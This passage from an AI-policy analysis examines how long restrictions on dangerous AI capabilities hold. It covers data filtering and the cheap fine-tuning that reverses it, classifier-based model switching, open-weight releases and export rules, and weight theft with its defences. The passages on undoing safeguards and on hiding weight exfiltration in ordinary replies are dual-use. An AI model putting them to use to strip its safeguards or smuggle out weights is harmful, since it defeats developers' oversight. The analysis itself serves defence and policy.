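Refusals would achieve more if the student started without the hazardous knowledge, and a developer can try to ensure this by filtering the student's pretraining data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. In the strictest version, they removed every pretraining document containing at least two terms from a list associated with biological threats, about 8 per cent of the total. In a milder version, they used a classifier to put harmless documents back during the last phase of training.

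The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on general tests. On the stricter of two tests of threat-related biology, they did no better than chance. They also withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out. That is more than ten times as much as safeguards added after pretraining could withstand. But filtered models could still use hazardous information when it appeared in the prompt, as it would if the model had a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with the same search tool could find the information without the model.

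A later paper, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026), suggests that filtering can be made more precise. It used medicine as a stand-in for a hazardous subject and removed individual words and phrases instead of whole documents. The largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. With whole-document filtering, the equivalent figure was about one-thirtieth. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew with size, so the method may be more effective on larger models. The filtered model was also easier to train to refuse medical questions, apparently because it could distinguish unfamiliar subjects from familiar ones.

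Other tests show that someone with the right data can undo filtering cheaply. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, removed viral proteins from the training data of models with up to 3 billion parameters. The largest model became noticeably worse at tasks involving viruses and stayed about as good at everything else. Restoring the lost ability by fine-tuning took $47 to $79 of computing time. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 if a suitable dataset were available.

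Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried to keep a model ignorant of medicine for longer by repeatedly training it to do worse on medical text during pretraining. With filtering alone, a model with about 1 billion parameters needed 0.1 million tokens of medical text to catch up with an unfiltered one. With the added suppression it needed 2.09 million, about 20 times as many but still only about 0.01 per cent of the roughly 20 billion tokens used in pretraining.

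The 0.1 million tokens are not directly comparable to the 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well small models predicted medical text, while O'Brien and colleagues asked larger models questions about biology. Text prediction may recover sooner, since a model can improve at it just by learning the style of medical papers.

In all these tests, computation was cheap and the researchers already had the missing data. Filtering is therefore a much better barrier against someone who can't get the data. A teacher's refusals also matter most in that case, because if the student lacks the hazardous facts and they are hard to find elsewhere, refusing removes one of the few remaining sources.

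However, the teacher's developer can't make a follower filter its data. Each company that publishes weights has to choose to filter, and some may choose not to. Filtering also looks much less promising for keeping hacking skills out of a model. The tests described here removed biological or medical material, which is a fairly distinct part of a model's training data. Removing everything that helps a model find software flaws would also remove much of what makes it a good programmer.

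### Blocking whole subjects

A closed developer can instead withhold harmless answers on subjects close to a hazardous one. Anthropic used to block only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. When it launched Fable 5 in June, it said this might no longer be enough, because models had become better at real scientific work and well-resourced actors might use them for dangerous research. It therefore sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, along with hacking requests and suspected distillation attempts.

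Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the classifiers screening requests for Fable also check files, search results and anything else the model reads, so text the user did not write can trigger a switch to another model. By October, Anthropic was sending flagged biology and chemistry requests to the newer Opus 5, while offensive hacking requests still went to Opus 4.8. The classifiers also covered attempts to extract a summary of the model's thinking and a few kinds of work on building advanced AI.

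If a teacher refuses only dangerous questions, a copier can still get its best answers on the surrounding chemistry. If the classifiers catch the whole subject, a weaker model answers instead, and the copier can learn from Fable 5 only what remains unblocked. The copier can still learn more about the blocked subject over time, because Anthropic replaces the weaker model with better ones. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says that Opus 5 is better at biology than Opus 4.8 but has similar biology safeguards, because it is less capable than Fable 5 of long research projects. The stronger Opus 5.5 has classifiers similar to Fable 5's.

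Blocking a subject is practical when most customers don't need it. Anthropic's early data showed that more than 95 per cent of Fable sessions involved no switch, and in those sessions Fable performed about as well as the restricted Mythos 5. A copier that evaded the distillation classifiers could therefore collect programming and reasoning examples of nearly Mythos quality. Blocking all programming would keep copiers from collecting examples of the skills behind vulnerability research, but it would remove one of the main reasons to buy the model.

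Refusals also hinder legitimate users. Anthropic does not recommend Fable for professional biology research or drug development, though it has set up a verification programme that gives approved life-science organisations access to its most capable models. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on DeepLearning.AI's website, reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some test questions or passed them to Opus 4.8. These incomplete evaluations make it harder for outsiders to measure the lag.

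### How much delay refusals add

Copying a teacher probably saves a follower three to seven months on abilities it can query freely. Refusals can at most remove that saving, because the follower can still develop the ability without the teacher's help.

For hacking, refusals probably add almost no extra delay. The lags measured for GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 already include any effect of American companies' refusals, so adding more time for refusals would count that effect twice. Better defences against distillation in general could still add some delay.

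In chemistry and biology, refusals might add two to four months. This assumes they preserve about 60 per cent of the three to seven months, in line with the chemistry result from Kaunismaa and colleagues. This is a rough guess, because closing 40 per cent of a gap in ability may not save 40 per cent of the time. Blocking the whole subject could push the delay towards the full seven months, but only if every developer with a good enough model did it. If one did not, copiers could use its model and the delay might disappear.

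Facts that a restricted model discovers itself could stay hidden longer, though not necessarily much longer. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 proposed a new mechanism for an *E. coli* protein, and that a laboratory working independently on the same problem soon published a study supporting it.

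## Whether the followers go on publishing their weights

If a follower catches up but doesn't publish its weights, the restriction on public access remains in place. If Z.ai had offered GLM-5.3 only as a service in August 2026, attackers would have had to wait for another company to release a downloadable model nearly as capable as Mythos Preview. Estimating how long a restriction will last therefore requires forecasting whether a handful of companies, most of them Chinese, will publish their weights and whether their governments will let them.

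### What publishing earns a follower

Chinese developers gave up revenue by publishing their weights but gained trust, worldwide use and a recognised name, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that by mid-2026 Chinese models handled roughly 61 per cent of the text passing through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many companies' models, and that Alibaba's Qwen family had passed a billion downloads. OpenRouter attracts people who shop around, so the Chinese share of the whole market is probably lower.

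Some customers also want a model that nobody can take away. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let any foreign person use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Fable did not return until 1 July. A business running downloaded weights on its own machines faces no such interruption. In *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, Lambert (2026) expects governments that want their own AI to start from open models, because they probably have no other way to begin.

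Chinese policy has also favoured publication. Xi Jinping reaffirmed China's commitment to open-source AI at a conference in July, according to the Trivium China Podcast episode *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments*. But the same episode discussed reports that the Ministry of Commerce was already talking to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting transfers of weights abroad.

### Why followers might stop

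The most ordinary reason to stop publishing weights is money. Other companies can host a published model and sell access to it, often without paying the developer. Lambert describes a crowded market in which only the most successful open models get any use, and he expects many small and mid-sized developers to move to a niche or a different business plan. The models are also getting bigger. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that Alibaba said in September it planned models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters. A company that pays for training on that scale has more reason to charge for the result.

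Misuse can bring blame and perhaps liability. In October, the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used DeepSeek's model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries, Ding and Anderson reported for Bloomberg in November. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, told an audience in Hong Kong that models would become good enough at hacking, and soon at biology, to do real harm. According to Lawfare, the US debate over Chinese models now includes the liability of companies that host them.

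Governments may also come to see a strong model as a strategic asset. Charles Li, an analyst at the security firm TeamT5, told Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly views hacking ability this way as Chinese models approach American ones.

### China's draft export rule

On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of export bans and licence requirements. Of the 23 that concern AI, six would be banned from export and 17 would need a licence, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal. The comment period closed on 15 November, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), dated 3 December, still describes the changes as a proposal.

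According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), one of the bans would apply to AI that generates malicious code and adapts it to escape detection, if the AI meets set thresholds and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Defenders also need AI that helps people find software vulnerabilities, and exporting it would require only a licence. A ministry spokesperson said the controls were meant to keep such tools from non-state groups and other malicious actors, according to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*.

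Under the draft's separate entry for general-purpose models, exporters would need a licence for the weights of any model that took at least 10²⁶ FLOP to train, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks in the world's top ten on measures such as performance, usage or safety. ChinaTalk found that by 20 October no released Chinese model had reached the computing threshold and only four, including Kimi K3, had passed the size threshold. The ranking test could cover many more, because the draft names no ranking body and a top-ten place on one narrow measure might be enough.

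China's commerce ministry says it wants to encourage open-source releases, although a licence requirement might seem to end free publication. In answers to reporters, reprinted in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), it distinguishes several ways of supplying a licensed model abroad.

| How foreigners get the model | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| They send requests through an app, website or programming interface | Not an export |
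| They download weights that the developer publishes as open source | Export, with an automatic licence |
| They use it on the developer's own cloud abroad | Export, with an automatic licence possible |
| They receive the weights privately to run themselves | Export, with an ordinary licence |
| They use technology that is already public | Outside the controls |

Automatic licences would presumably not help with a technology on the banned list, and it is unclear whether a general model that can write working exploits belongs on that list. Jincheng Tongda & Neal suggest it may matter whether a system is aimed mainly at sensitive targets, a test that would exempt most general models. Akin calls the scope unsettled. If the ban is read broadly, no Chinese developer could publish another model like GLM-5.3. A narrow reading would stop only purpose-built attack tools and would hardly lengthen any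 exclusivity window.

One part of the announcement took effect at once, requiring companies to register exports of the listed technologies beforehand until the final catalogue comes into force. On 22 October a social media account run by China's state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then published models, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. That was six days after the announcement, so registration need not cause much delay. The draft may even speed up some releases, because developers have a reason to publish their largest models before the final rule arrives, as ChinaTalk points out.

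Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, concludes that Beijing is making clear that it can shut off the supply of open models, but is not doing so. The licensing system supports her view, because once developers have to apply, officials can stop granting automatic approval without building a new system.

### The releases of November

By November some developers had begun to limit what they released. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba introduced its latest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. Tencent reduced the hacking capabilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it, and Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Z.ai had taken a smaller step in August, delaying GLM-5.3 by two weeks before publishing it. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* treats the possible move away from open weights as a question of AI sovereignty, meaning a country's ability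 to run AI without depending on a foreign supplier.

Ding and Anderson connect these decisions to the government's proposal, and the timing fits. But Yao's remarks suggest that Tencent had safety reasons of its own, and Alibaba may want to sell access. The motive affects how long the change will last. A lenient final rule won't lead Alibaba to publish the weights if it is protecting revenue, but it could publish them soon after the rule comes out if it is only waiting for the ministry. Whatever the motive, withholding the weights of one flagship model is weak evidence of a lasting policy.

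### Whether a reduced ability stays reduced

How long a reduction in capability lasts depends on how the developer made it. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) warn in *Beyond the Binary* that users can get round a model's refusals if the developer only trained it to refuse. If the developer left hacking material out of the training data, someone has to restore the missing ability. Xiaojian Li, founder of the AI safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing such material balances cost and effectiveness well but is "not perfect".

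Anyone with the right dataset could cheaply reverse the filters that researchers tested on biological data, and hacking knowledge is probably harder to filter out. A skilled team could also take any published model that programs well and try the kind of extra post-training that Z.ai gave GLM-5.3.

A reduction of this kind should still keep the ability from people who can only download a model and run it. It might delay a team that knows how to train models by a few weeks to a few months, though that is a guess. To find out whether a release has ended a restriction, evaluators should test the model again after further training on hacking tasks, because scores for the model as published measure only what the least skilled users can get from it.

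### The American argument

The United States has not banned open weights. According to Lawfare, some officials had suggested restricting Chinese open models in retaliation for distillation, and in July Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations responded with a letter warning against broad restrictions.

Anthropic also opposes a blanket ban, although it competes with free models. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He wants export controls on chips, action against distillation and safety tests for all sufficiently powerful models, open or closed. Nvidia has less to lose by opposing a ban, because people who run open models need chips.

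An August article in Tech Policy Press agrees that a ban would be a terrible idea, but argues that the government's review of AI risks should also cover open-weight models. Such a review could affect the decision to publish a model's weights only if it came before publication, and CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.3 came afterward.

### What the law can reach

A government can order a developer on its territory not to publish a model's weights. American export law looks broad enough for this, but Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, explains that officials have yet to settle what counts as an export when the weights stay in the country and foreigners only send requests. In June the Commerce Department treated such use as an export, while China's ministry has taken the opposite view. A licensing scheme for publication could also face a constitutional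 challenge in the United States. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but recommends building free-speech protections into any such scheme.

Once weights are published, governments can do much less to restrict access. Khawam argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. A government can punish the developer or act against companies that host the model, but it can't remove the copies on private computers. An article in Just Security argues that export controls on open models would destroy open access by forcing developers to check who their users are, and would do little about domestic misuse. In *Where the Weight Lies*, Meyers (2026) asks whether anyone could implement a ban at all.

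An American ban on publishing weights would not stop Z.ai from doing so in China, and a Chinese ban would not apply to Meta or Nvidia, which also publish theirs.

### Irreversibility and dependence

The best argument for withholding weights is that publication is permanent. Evaluators often learn what a model can do only after its release, so a developer that publishes is betting that nobody will discover capabilities much more dangerous than those already known.

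Those who favour publication worry about who would control access to models if the weights were not published. The June order was an unpublished letter, and National Law Review notes that it cut most of the world off from the most capable models for three weeks. President Macron of France warned at that month's G7 summit that cutting off access in this way would damage the economies building on American AI, and the American companies too. Another article in Just Security argues that most governments, universities and start-ups will never be able to build frontier models themselves, and that if American developers stopped publishing, these users would turn to Chinese models.

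The policy writer Dean Ball makes an economic case against open weights, calling them "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment in frontier models. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) replies that he misunderstands how markets create value, and that a mix of open and closed models helps defensive tools spread. Leading developers have kept raising their spending even though open-weight models are only months behind. This counts against a strong version of Ball's claim, though developers might have spent more without the competition.

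Dependence is a good reason to publish models that write, program and analyse well, but a much weaker reason to publish the ability to break into browsers, which few customers need. Both abilities come in the same weights, and developers may be unable to separate them securely. Holding back only those models that cross a new danger threshold, for some months, seems reasonable, since customers would keep every model already published. This policy would, however, give each government a power that it could stretch to cover ordinary models.

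### The chance that somebody publishes

A restriction survives only if every follower that matches the capability holds back. If *n* developers match it and each independently publishes at full strength with probability *p*, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*

If each of five developers independently has a 30 per cent chance of publishing its weights, the chance that at least one does is 83 per cent. At 10 per cent each, it is 41 per cent. Alibaba's decision to close one model therefore changes little while several other developers go on publishing.

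But Chinese developers answer to the same government, so their decisions are not independent. If there were a 30 per cent chance that Beijing would block all five from publishing, the 83 per cent chance would fall to 58 per cent. American or European developers that publish their weights could raise the figure again if they got close enough to the frontier.

These inputs are guesses, but a reasonable starting estimate is a chance of about 60 per cent that someone publishes the weights of a full-strength equivalent within six months of a follower first matching a restricted hacking capability. The plausible range is perhaps 40 to 80 per cent. The low end would be reasonable if China adopted a final rule that clearly banned exporting general models able to build exploits, and the high end if someone published another strong hacking model with its abilities intact.

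## The risk that weights are stolen

A developer that catches up through its own training or through distillation needs months and usually ends up with a weaker model. A thief who copies the weights gets the original model at once, including abilities that the public version withholds and that a distiller can hardly query. The thief also avoids the developer's filters and monitoring and can remove the refusal training, as Thiergart warned in *Security* (2025), a talk on protecting data centres.

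The thief also avoids the cost of training, which the research organisation RAND put at nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). For a Chinese developer, chips may be harder to find than money, and a stolen model requires only enough chips to run it. Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* reports that DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors he needed 200,000 of Huawei's 950 chips to train a frontier model and could get only 16,000.

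### Nine kinds of attack, five levels of defence

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal weights in nine categories. Four categories cover familiar hacking: running unauthorised code, using stolen credentials, breaking the system that controls access, and going round it, for instance through a forgotten copy on a less secure machine. The other five are attacks specific to AI, eavesdropping and other ways into closed networks, physical entry, attacks through suppliers, and the use of human agents, whom the thief may bribe, blackmail or plant as employees. A strong defence against one category does not protect against the others. Eight of the 38 methods are probably beyond criminals but feasible for capable states, so a company that plans only for criminals may overlook them.

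RAND then defined five security levels by the attackers each should usually stop.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor authentication, ordinary commercial security products |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or opportunistic efforts | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
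| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist organisations, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Staff reach the weights only through software that hinders copying; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on outgoing data; four layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for weights not in production use; eight layers |

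*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) describes an attacker at SL5, the top security level, as about 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. RAND said in 2024 that no company could yet reach SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. Its experts largely agreed about the first two levels but disagreed deeply about the top two. Some thought SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no defence would seriously hinder the most capable states.

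### What laboratories have reached

In May 2025 Thiergart, who co-leads an industry task force on SL5, estimated that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3. She thought a few might have started on SL4 and that some were far behind. This was her impression, since companies don't publish their security levels.

In the same month, Anthropic adopted its ASL-3 standard for Claude Opus 4. ASL-3 is a level on Anthropic's own scale, but it is aimed at much the same attackers as RAND's SL3, namely sophisticated groups without state backing. The company described more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must approve access to the weights. It considered theft unlikely with these controls in place. However, its policy did not require ASL-3 to stop sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state.

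Google DeepMind set a lower security target for some dangerous abilities. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reports that it recommended security in line with SL2 for models that could greatly help with hacking, although it recognised that well-resourced states might want them. It recommended SL4 for models that could automate AI research, but said the whole frontier industry would have to adopt that level together. A company that adopts SL4 on its own bears the cost and slows its research, while its rivals may still have equally dangerous weights stolen.

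By 2026, estimates of frontier companies' security had risen slightly. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a commentary written after the launch of Mythos Preview, placed these companies broadly at SL3. If that is right, they can expect to stop most criminals but not a determined intelligence service.

### Slowing the transfer

Weights are very large files, and defenders can use this to their advantage by limiting how fast data leaves the building. If a model has *N* parameters stored at *b* bytes each, and the connection carries *r* bits a second, copying it out takes

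*T* = 8*Nb* / *r*

seconds. A model with a trillion parameters at one byte each occupies 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits.

| Limit on outgoing data | Time to copy 1 terabyte | Time if the thief compresses it to a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours | 33 minutes |
| 10 megabits a second | 9 days | 2.3 days |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 23 days |

The last column is included because *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) found that compressed weights can be copied out much faster than their raw size suggests. The limit also has to apply to the combined output of every site that holds a copy. A thief with access to ten data centres, each limited to 1 megabit a second, could take a tenth of the model from each and finish in about nine days.

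A limit on data transfers that is built into hardware holds even if nobody notices the attack. Anthropic uses its limits mainly to detect theft, because a large transfer stands out and security systems can block it. In 2025 it called these controls "preliminary" and hoped eventually to tighten them enough that a thief would struggle to finish stealing the weights before being caught.

Limiting outgoing data to prevent theft of the weights also limits what customers can receive. At four bytes per token, 1 terabyte is about 250 billion tokens of text. Lambert estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax together collected 150 to 400 billion tokens from Claude, so Anthropic may have sent these two companies about as much data as a trillion-parameter model contains. A very tight limit on a popular service would therefore interrupt ordinary use. RAND's experts argued heatedly about output limits. Some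 considered them extremely useful and nearly harmless to legitimate work, while others thought them both ineffective and very disruptive.

Compression can also help the defender. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that text generally compresses better than weights do, so a developer can compress its replies and lower the limit on outgoing data. The paper also suggests letting the most capable model send only very short answers to a weaker model, which writes the full reply outside the protected area. Developers can further reduce outgoing data by removing the model's reasoning before a reply leaves, or by moving systems that need a lot of data inside the protected area.

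A thief might also hide pieces of the weights in replies that look normal. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checking whether replies match what the model should have produced, so that a covert theft would take days or years instead of minutes or hours. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) improves on this with a test that can run after every reply while keeping the chance of any false alarm below a chosen level. The test missed some attacks that leaked only a few hundredths of a bit per token, at least within the first 250 replies. At 0.03 bits per token, leaking a terabyte would take about 270 trillion tokens, which makes stealing the whole model hopeless, but leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take fewer than 9,000.

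### What a limit on outgoing data does not stop

A limit on the network connection doesn't stop someone from carrying a storage device out of the data centre. It also doesn't protect copies held elsewhere, such as on a partner's servers or a researcher's laptop, which Thiergart said some laboratories still allowed in 2025.

It also cannot protect ideas. According to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a spy can learn some training methods in a brief conversation or by looking at a screen. Thiergart noted that a valuable method may be only a couple of lines of code. A follower who learns it still has to pay for training, so stolen methods only help the follower reach the capability sooner, whereas stolen weights give the thief the capability immediately.

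### Leaks so far

RAND counts one known case, and arguably a second, in which a leading model's weights leaked and could not be recovered. Meta had shared the weights of its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and in March 2023 someone posted them online. In January 2024 the chief executive of the French company Mistral confirmed that an early model had leaked, and blamed an employee of a customer with early access. In both cases the developer had already shared the weights with outsiders, so nobody needed to break into its systems.

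The later incidents involved source code or unauthorised use of a model rather than stolen weights. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published about 500,000 lines of source code in a release of its programming tool, Claude Code, but Fortune (2026) reported that this did not expose the weights. In April an unauthorised group was reportedly using Mythos Preview through one of Anthropic's vendors, without holding a copy of the model (Fortune, 2026). In September a seller offered code that appeared to come from Mistral. The company denied a new breach (Amir, 2026), and the code closely resembled material leaked in May.

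No developer or government has publicly confirmed the theft of a closed frontier model's weights. This is evidence against theft by people who would publish the weights, but little evidence against theft by spies. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Victims may also not know they have been robbed, since skilled intruders often stay hidden for years.

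### Theft by a state and theft that ends in publication

A state that stole weights would probably keep them secret, as the Soviet Union did with the bomb designs its spies obtained from the Manhattan Project. Publishing the weights would give the state's enemies the same capability and alert the developer, which might then close the route the spies hoped to use again. Defenders would therefore still have time to prepare before criminals got the capability.

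Criminals could sell the weights, demand a ransom or use the model themselves, and each buyer or accomplice makes a wider leak more likely. Activists or a disgruntled employee might publish them immediately. The exclusivity window would end the day a thief removed the safeguards and distributed the unrestricted model at scale, as *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns could happen.

State theft could also lead to publication indirectly. A government might pass the weights to a domestic company, which could train its own model on the stolen model's outputs and publish the result. Outsiders would see the company catching up unusually fast and might attribute this to ordinary distillation or good engineering. Secret theft could therefore shorten the measured lag without outsiders knowing why, though there is no public evidence that this has happened.

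### Why a longer lag makes theft more tempting

Stolen weights lose most of their value if an equivalent model will soon be free to download. Suppose that model becomes available *L* months after the developer first admits users, and a thief has a working copy after *d* months. The thief then has a model that outsiders cannot download for *L* − *d* months. If *d* is 3, this period is 2 months when *L* is 5 and 9 months when *L* is 12, so it grows more than fourfold when the lag little more than doubles.

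Measures that delay followers, such as defences against distillation or controls on chips, give thieves more reason to steal a model's weights, as does a large jump in ability. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* observed that the incentive to steal the company's weights had risen significantly. A developer that expects to stay ahead for a year needs better security than one that expects a rival model to be downloadable within months.

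*AI Security Priorities* also says that theft could erase "potentially years" of technological advantage. The lags measured so far are mostly between 4 and 10 months, so "years" would be an exaggeration for most current abilities. But a model can be worth stealing even if it is only a few months ahead, because an intelligence service may need it for only one operation or may want to use it to build the next model.

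By the same reasoning, a limit on outgoing data need not make theft impossible, as long as it makes copying the weights take about as long as the lag. If Mythos Preview had occupied 1 terabyte, a thief who started copying it at 1 megabit a second on the day of its announcement would have finished 50 days before Z.ai published GLM-5.3. At about 650 kilobits a second, the transfer would have taken the whole 143 days between the announcement and GLM-5.3's publication. A thief who compressed the weights, or who got in before the announcement, would have finished earlier.

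A theft that ended in publication would be hard to miss, so the absence of one is useful evidence. Between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and late 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google together went about 11 company-years without such a case. A rate of one case every 11 company-years would give a single developer about a 3.5 per cent chance of such a theft over 143 days, and the true figure could well be lower. Secret thefts by states can't be counted in this way. If leading companies are at SL3, a reasonable guess is that a model a capable state badly wants has a 10 to 30 per cent chance of being secretly stolen over the same period, but this rests on judgement alone.

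## Fine-tuning, cloud hosting and partners as gaps in closed access

Someone who wants a restricted capability may not need to steal the weights. A model is closed if its developer keeps the weights, but that doesn't determine who can use it or what they can do with it. Customers may train their own versions, cloud companies run the model for their clients, and vetted partners get versions with fewer safeguards. Each channel takes some control away from the developer, even though none of these users receives the weights.

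### Customer fine-tuning

To fine-tune a closed model, a customer uploads examples of the behaviour they want, and the developer or a cloud company trains a separate version on those examples. The customer can send requests to that version but can't download it. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards, so the customer's version may be less safe than the one the developer tested.

A developer that runs the fine-tuning service itself can screen customers' examples before training, test each new version, monitor requests to it and delete it. But it can't rely on a single round of safety tests, because each customer's version may behave differently. Classifiers that run as separate models, as Fable's do, should keep working, since fine-tuning changes only the main model, but a probe that reads the main model's internal activity could become less reliable.

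The simplest precaution is not to offer fine-tuning on the most dangerous models. Anthropic did not mention customer fine-tuning when it launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5. OpenAI does not mention it either in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), which describes its programme for vetted security workers. These omissions do not prove that either company bans it, but both companies describe loosening safeguards themselves for users they have vetted, which leaves only a few versions to test.

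### Models on other companies' clouds

Many businesses use Claude through a cloud company such as Amazon Web Services, Google or Microsoft. The cloud company runs the model, so it also has to protect the weights, and thieves have another possible target. The cloud company also receives the customers' requests, which the developer may never see.

AWS has twice changed its rules for handling customers' Claude requests and the model's answers. With earlier Claude models, these stayed inside AWS's systems, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). When Fable 5 launched in June, AWS customers who wanted it had to let Anthropic keep their requests and answers for 30 days and have people review them. According to AWS's *Data retention*, the company now keeps Fable traffic itself for up to 30 days, may have its own staff review it, and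 does not share it with Anthropic.

Anthropic therefore depends on AWS to notice misuse there. Keeping traffic for 30 days is also less useful for detecting an attack spread over many requests if those requests go to several companies. Anthropic, AWS, Google and Microsoft might each see a quarter of an attack and find nothing suspicious unless they share information.

Some traffic leaves no record to review. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, customers in the Enterprise Frontier Safeguards programme are exempt from data retention until 31 December 2026. After that, AWS plans to let them store the data themselves, under their own encryption keys. For OpenAI's closed models, AWS keeps only the requests that a classifier flags, so nobody can later look for attacks that the classifier missed.

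The developer can cut off access by withdrawing the model from the cloud service, and the cloud company can do so by closing a customer's account. But the developer has less basis for deciding whom to cut off if it can't see the requests.

### Tiered access in practice

Because Fable and Mythos are the same model, Anthropic can move a customer from one to the other without training anything new. OpenAI had three levels of access for GPT-5.5 in May 2026.

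| Version | Who could use it | What it allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Everyone | Most work; Opus 4.8 answered requests about hacking, biology and chemistry |
| Mythos 5 for security | Project Glasswing partners | Hacking safeguards lifted |
| Mythos 5 for biology (planned at launch) | Selected researchers | Biology and chemistry safeguards lifted, hacking safeguards kept |
| GPT-5.5 | Everyone | General work, including secure coding |
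| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber | Verified defenders | Malware analysis, checking flaws and repairs |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Selected defenders of critical infrastructure | Authorised attacks on systems to test their security |

OpenAI uses a publicly known flaw in React, a tool for building websites, to show how the access levels differ. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses to write a demonstration attack. With trusted access, it writes one and tries it on a vulnerable server built for the purpose, but won't run it against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber prepares a test against the live site.

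A request to test a website looks much the same whether or not the user has the owner's permission, so OpenAI also has to rely on vetting and monitoring. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reports that individuals can verify their identity online and companies can apply through an OpenAI representative. Since 1 June 2026, individuals using the most permissive models have also had to turn on extra protection against stolen passwords. NeuronFeed quotes an OpenAI spokesperson as saying the programme had reached "thousands of verified defenders", a figure that covers the whole programme, not just GPT-5.5-Cyber.

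Anthropic began with far fewer users. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that about 50 partners had access to Mythos Preview from early April and that about 150 more, in over 15 countries, would join from June once they met its security requirements. Anthropic chose organisations whose software many others depend on, and estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It also expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would eventually need the most advanced hacking tools, which is too many to vet as closely as the first 50.

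Both companies have since changed their tiers. In May, OpenAI described GPT-5.5-Cyber as mainly more permissive than GPT-5.5, not much more capable. By late June, OpenAI had made GPT-5.5-Cyber more permissive and more capable, and the model beat Mythos 5 on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*. With GPT-6 Astra in September, OpenAI planned to limit the most advanced hacking features to a small group of testers.

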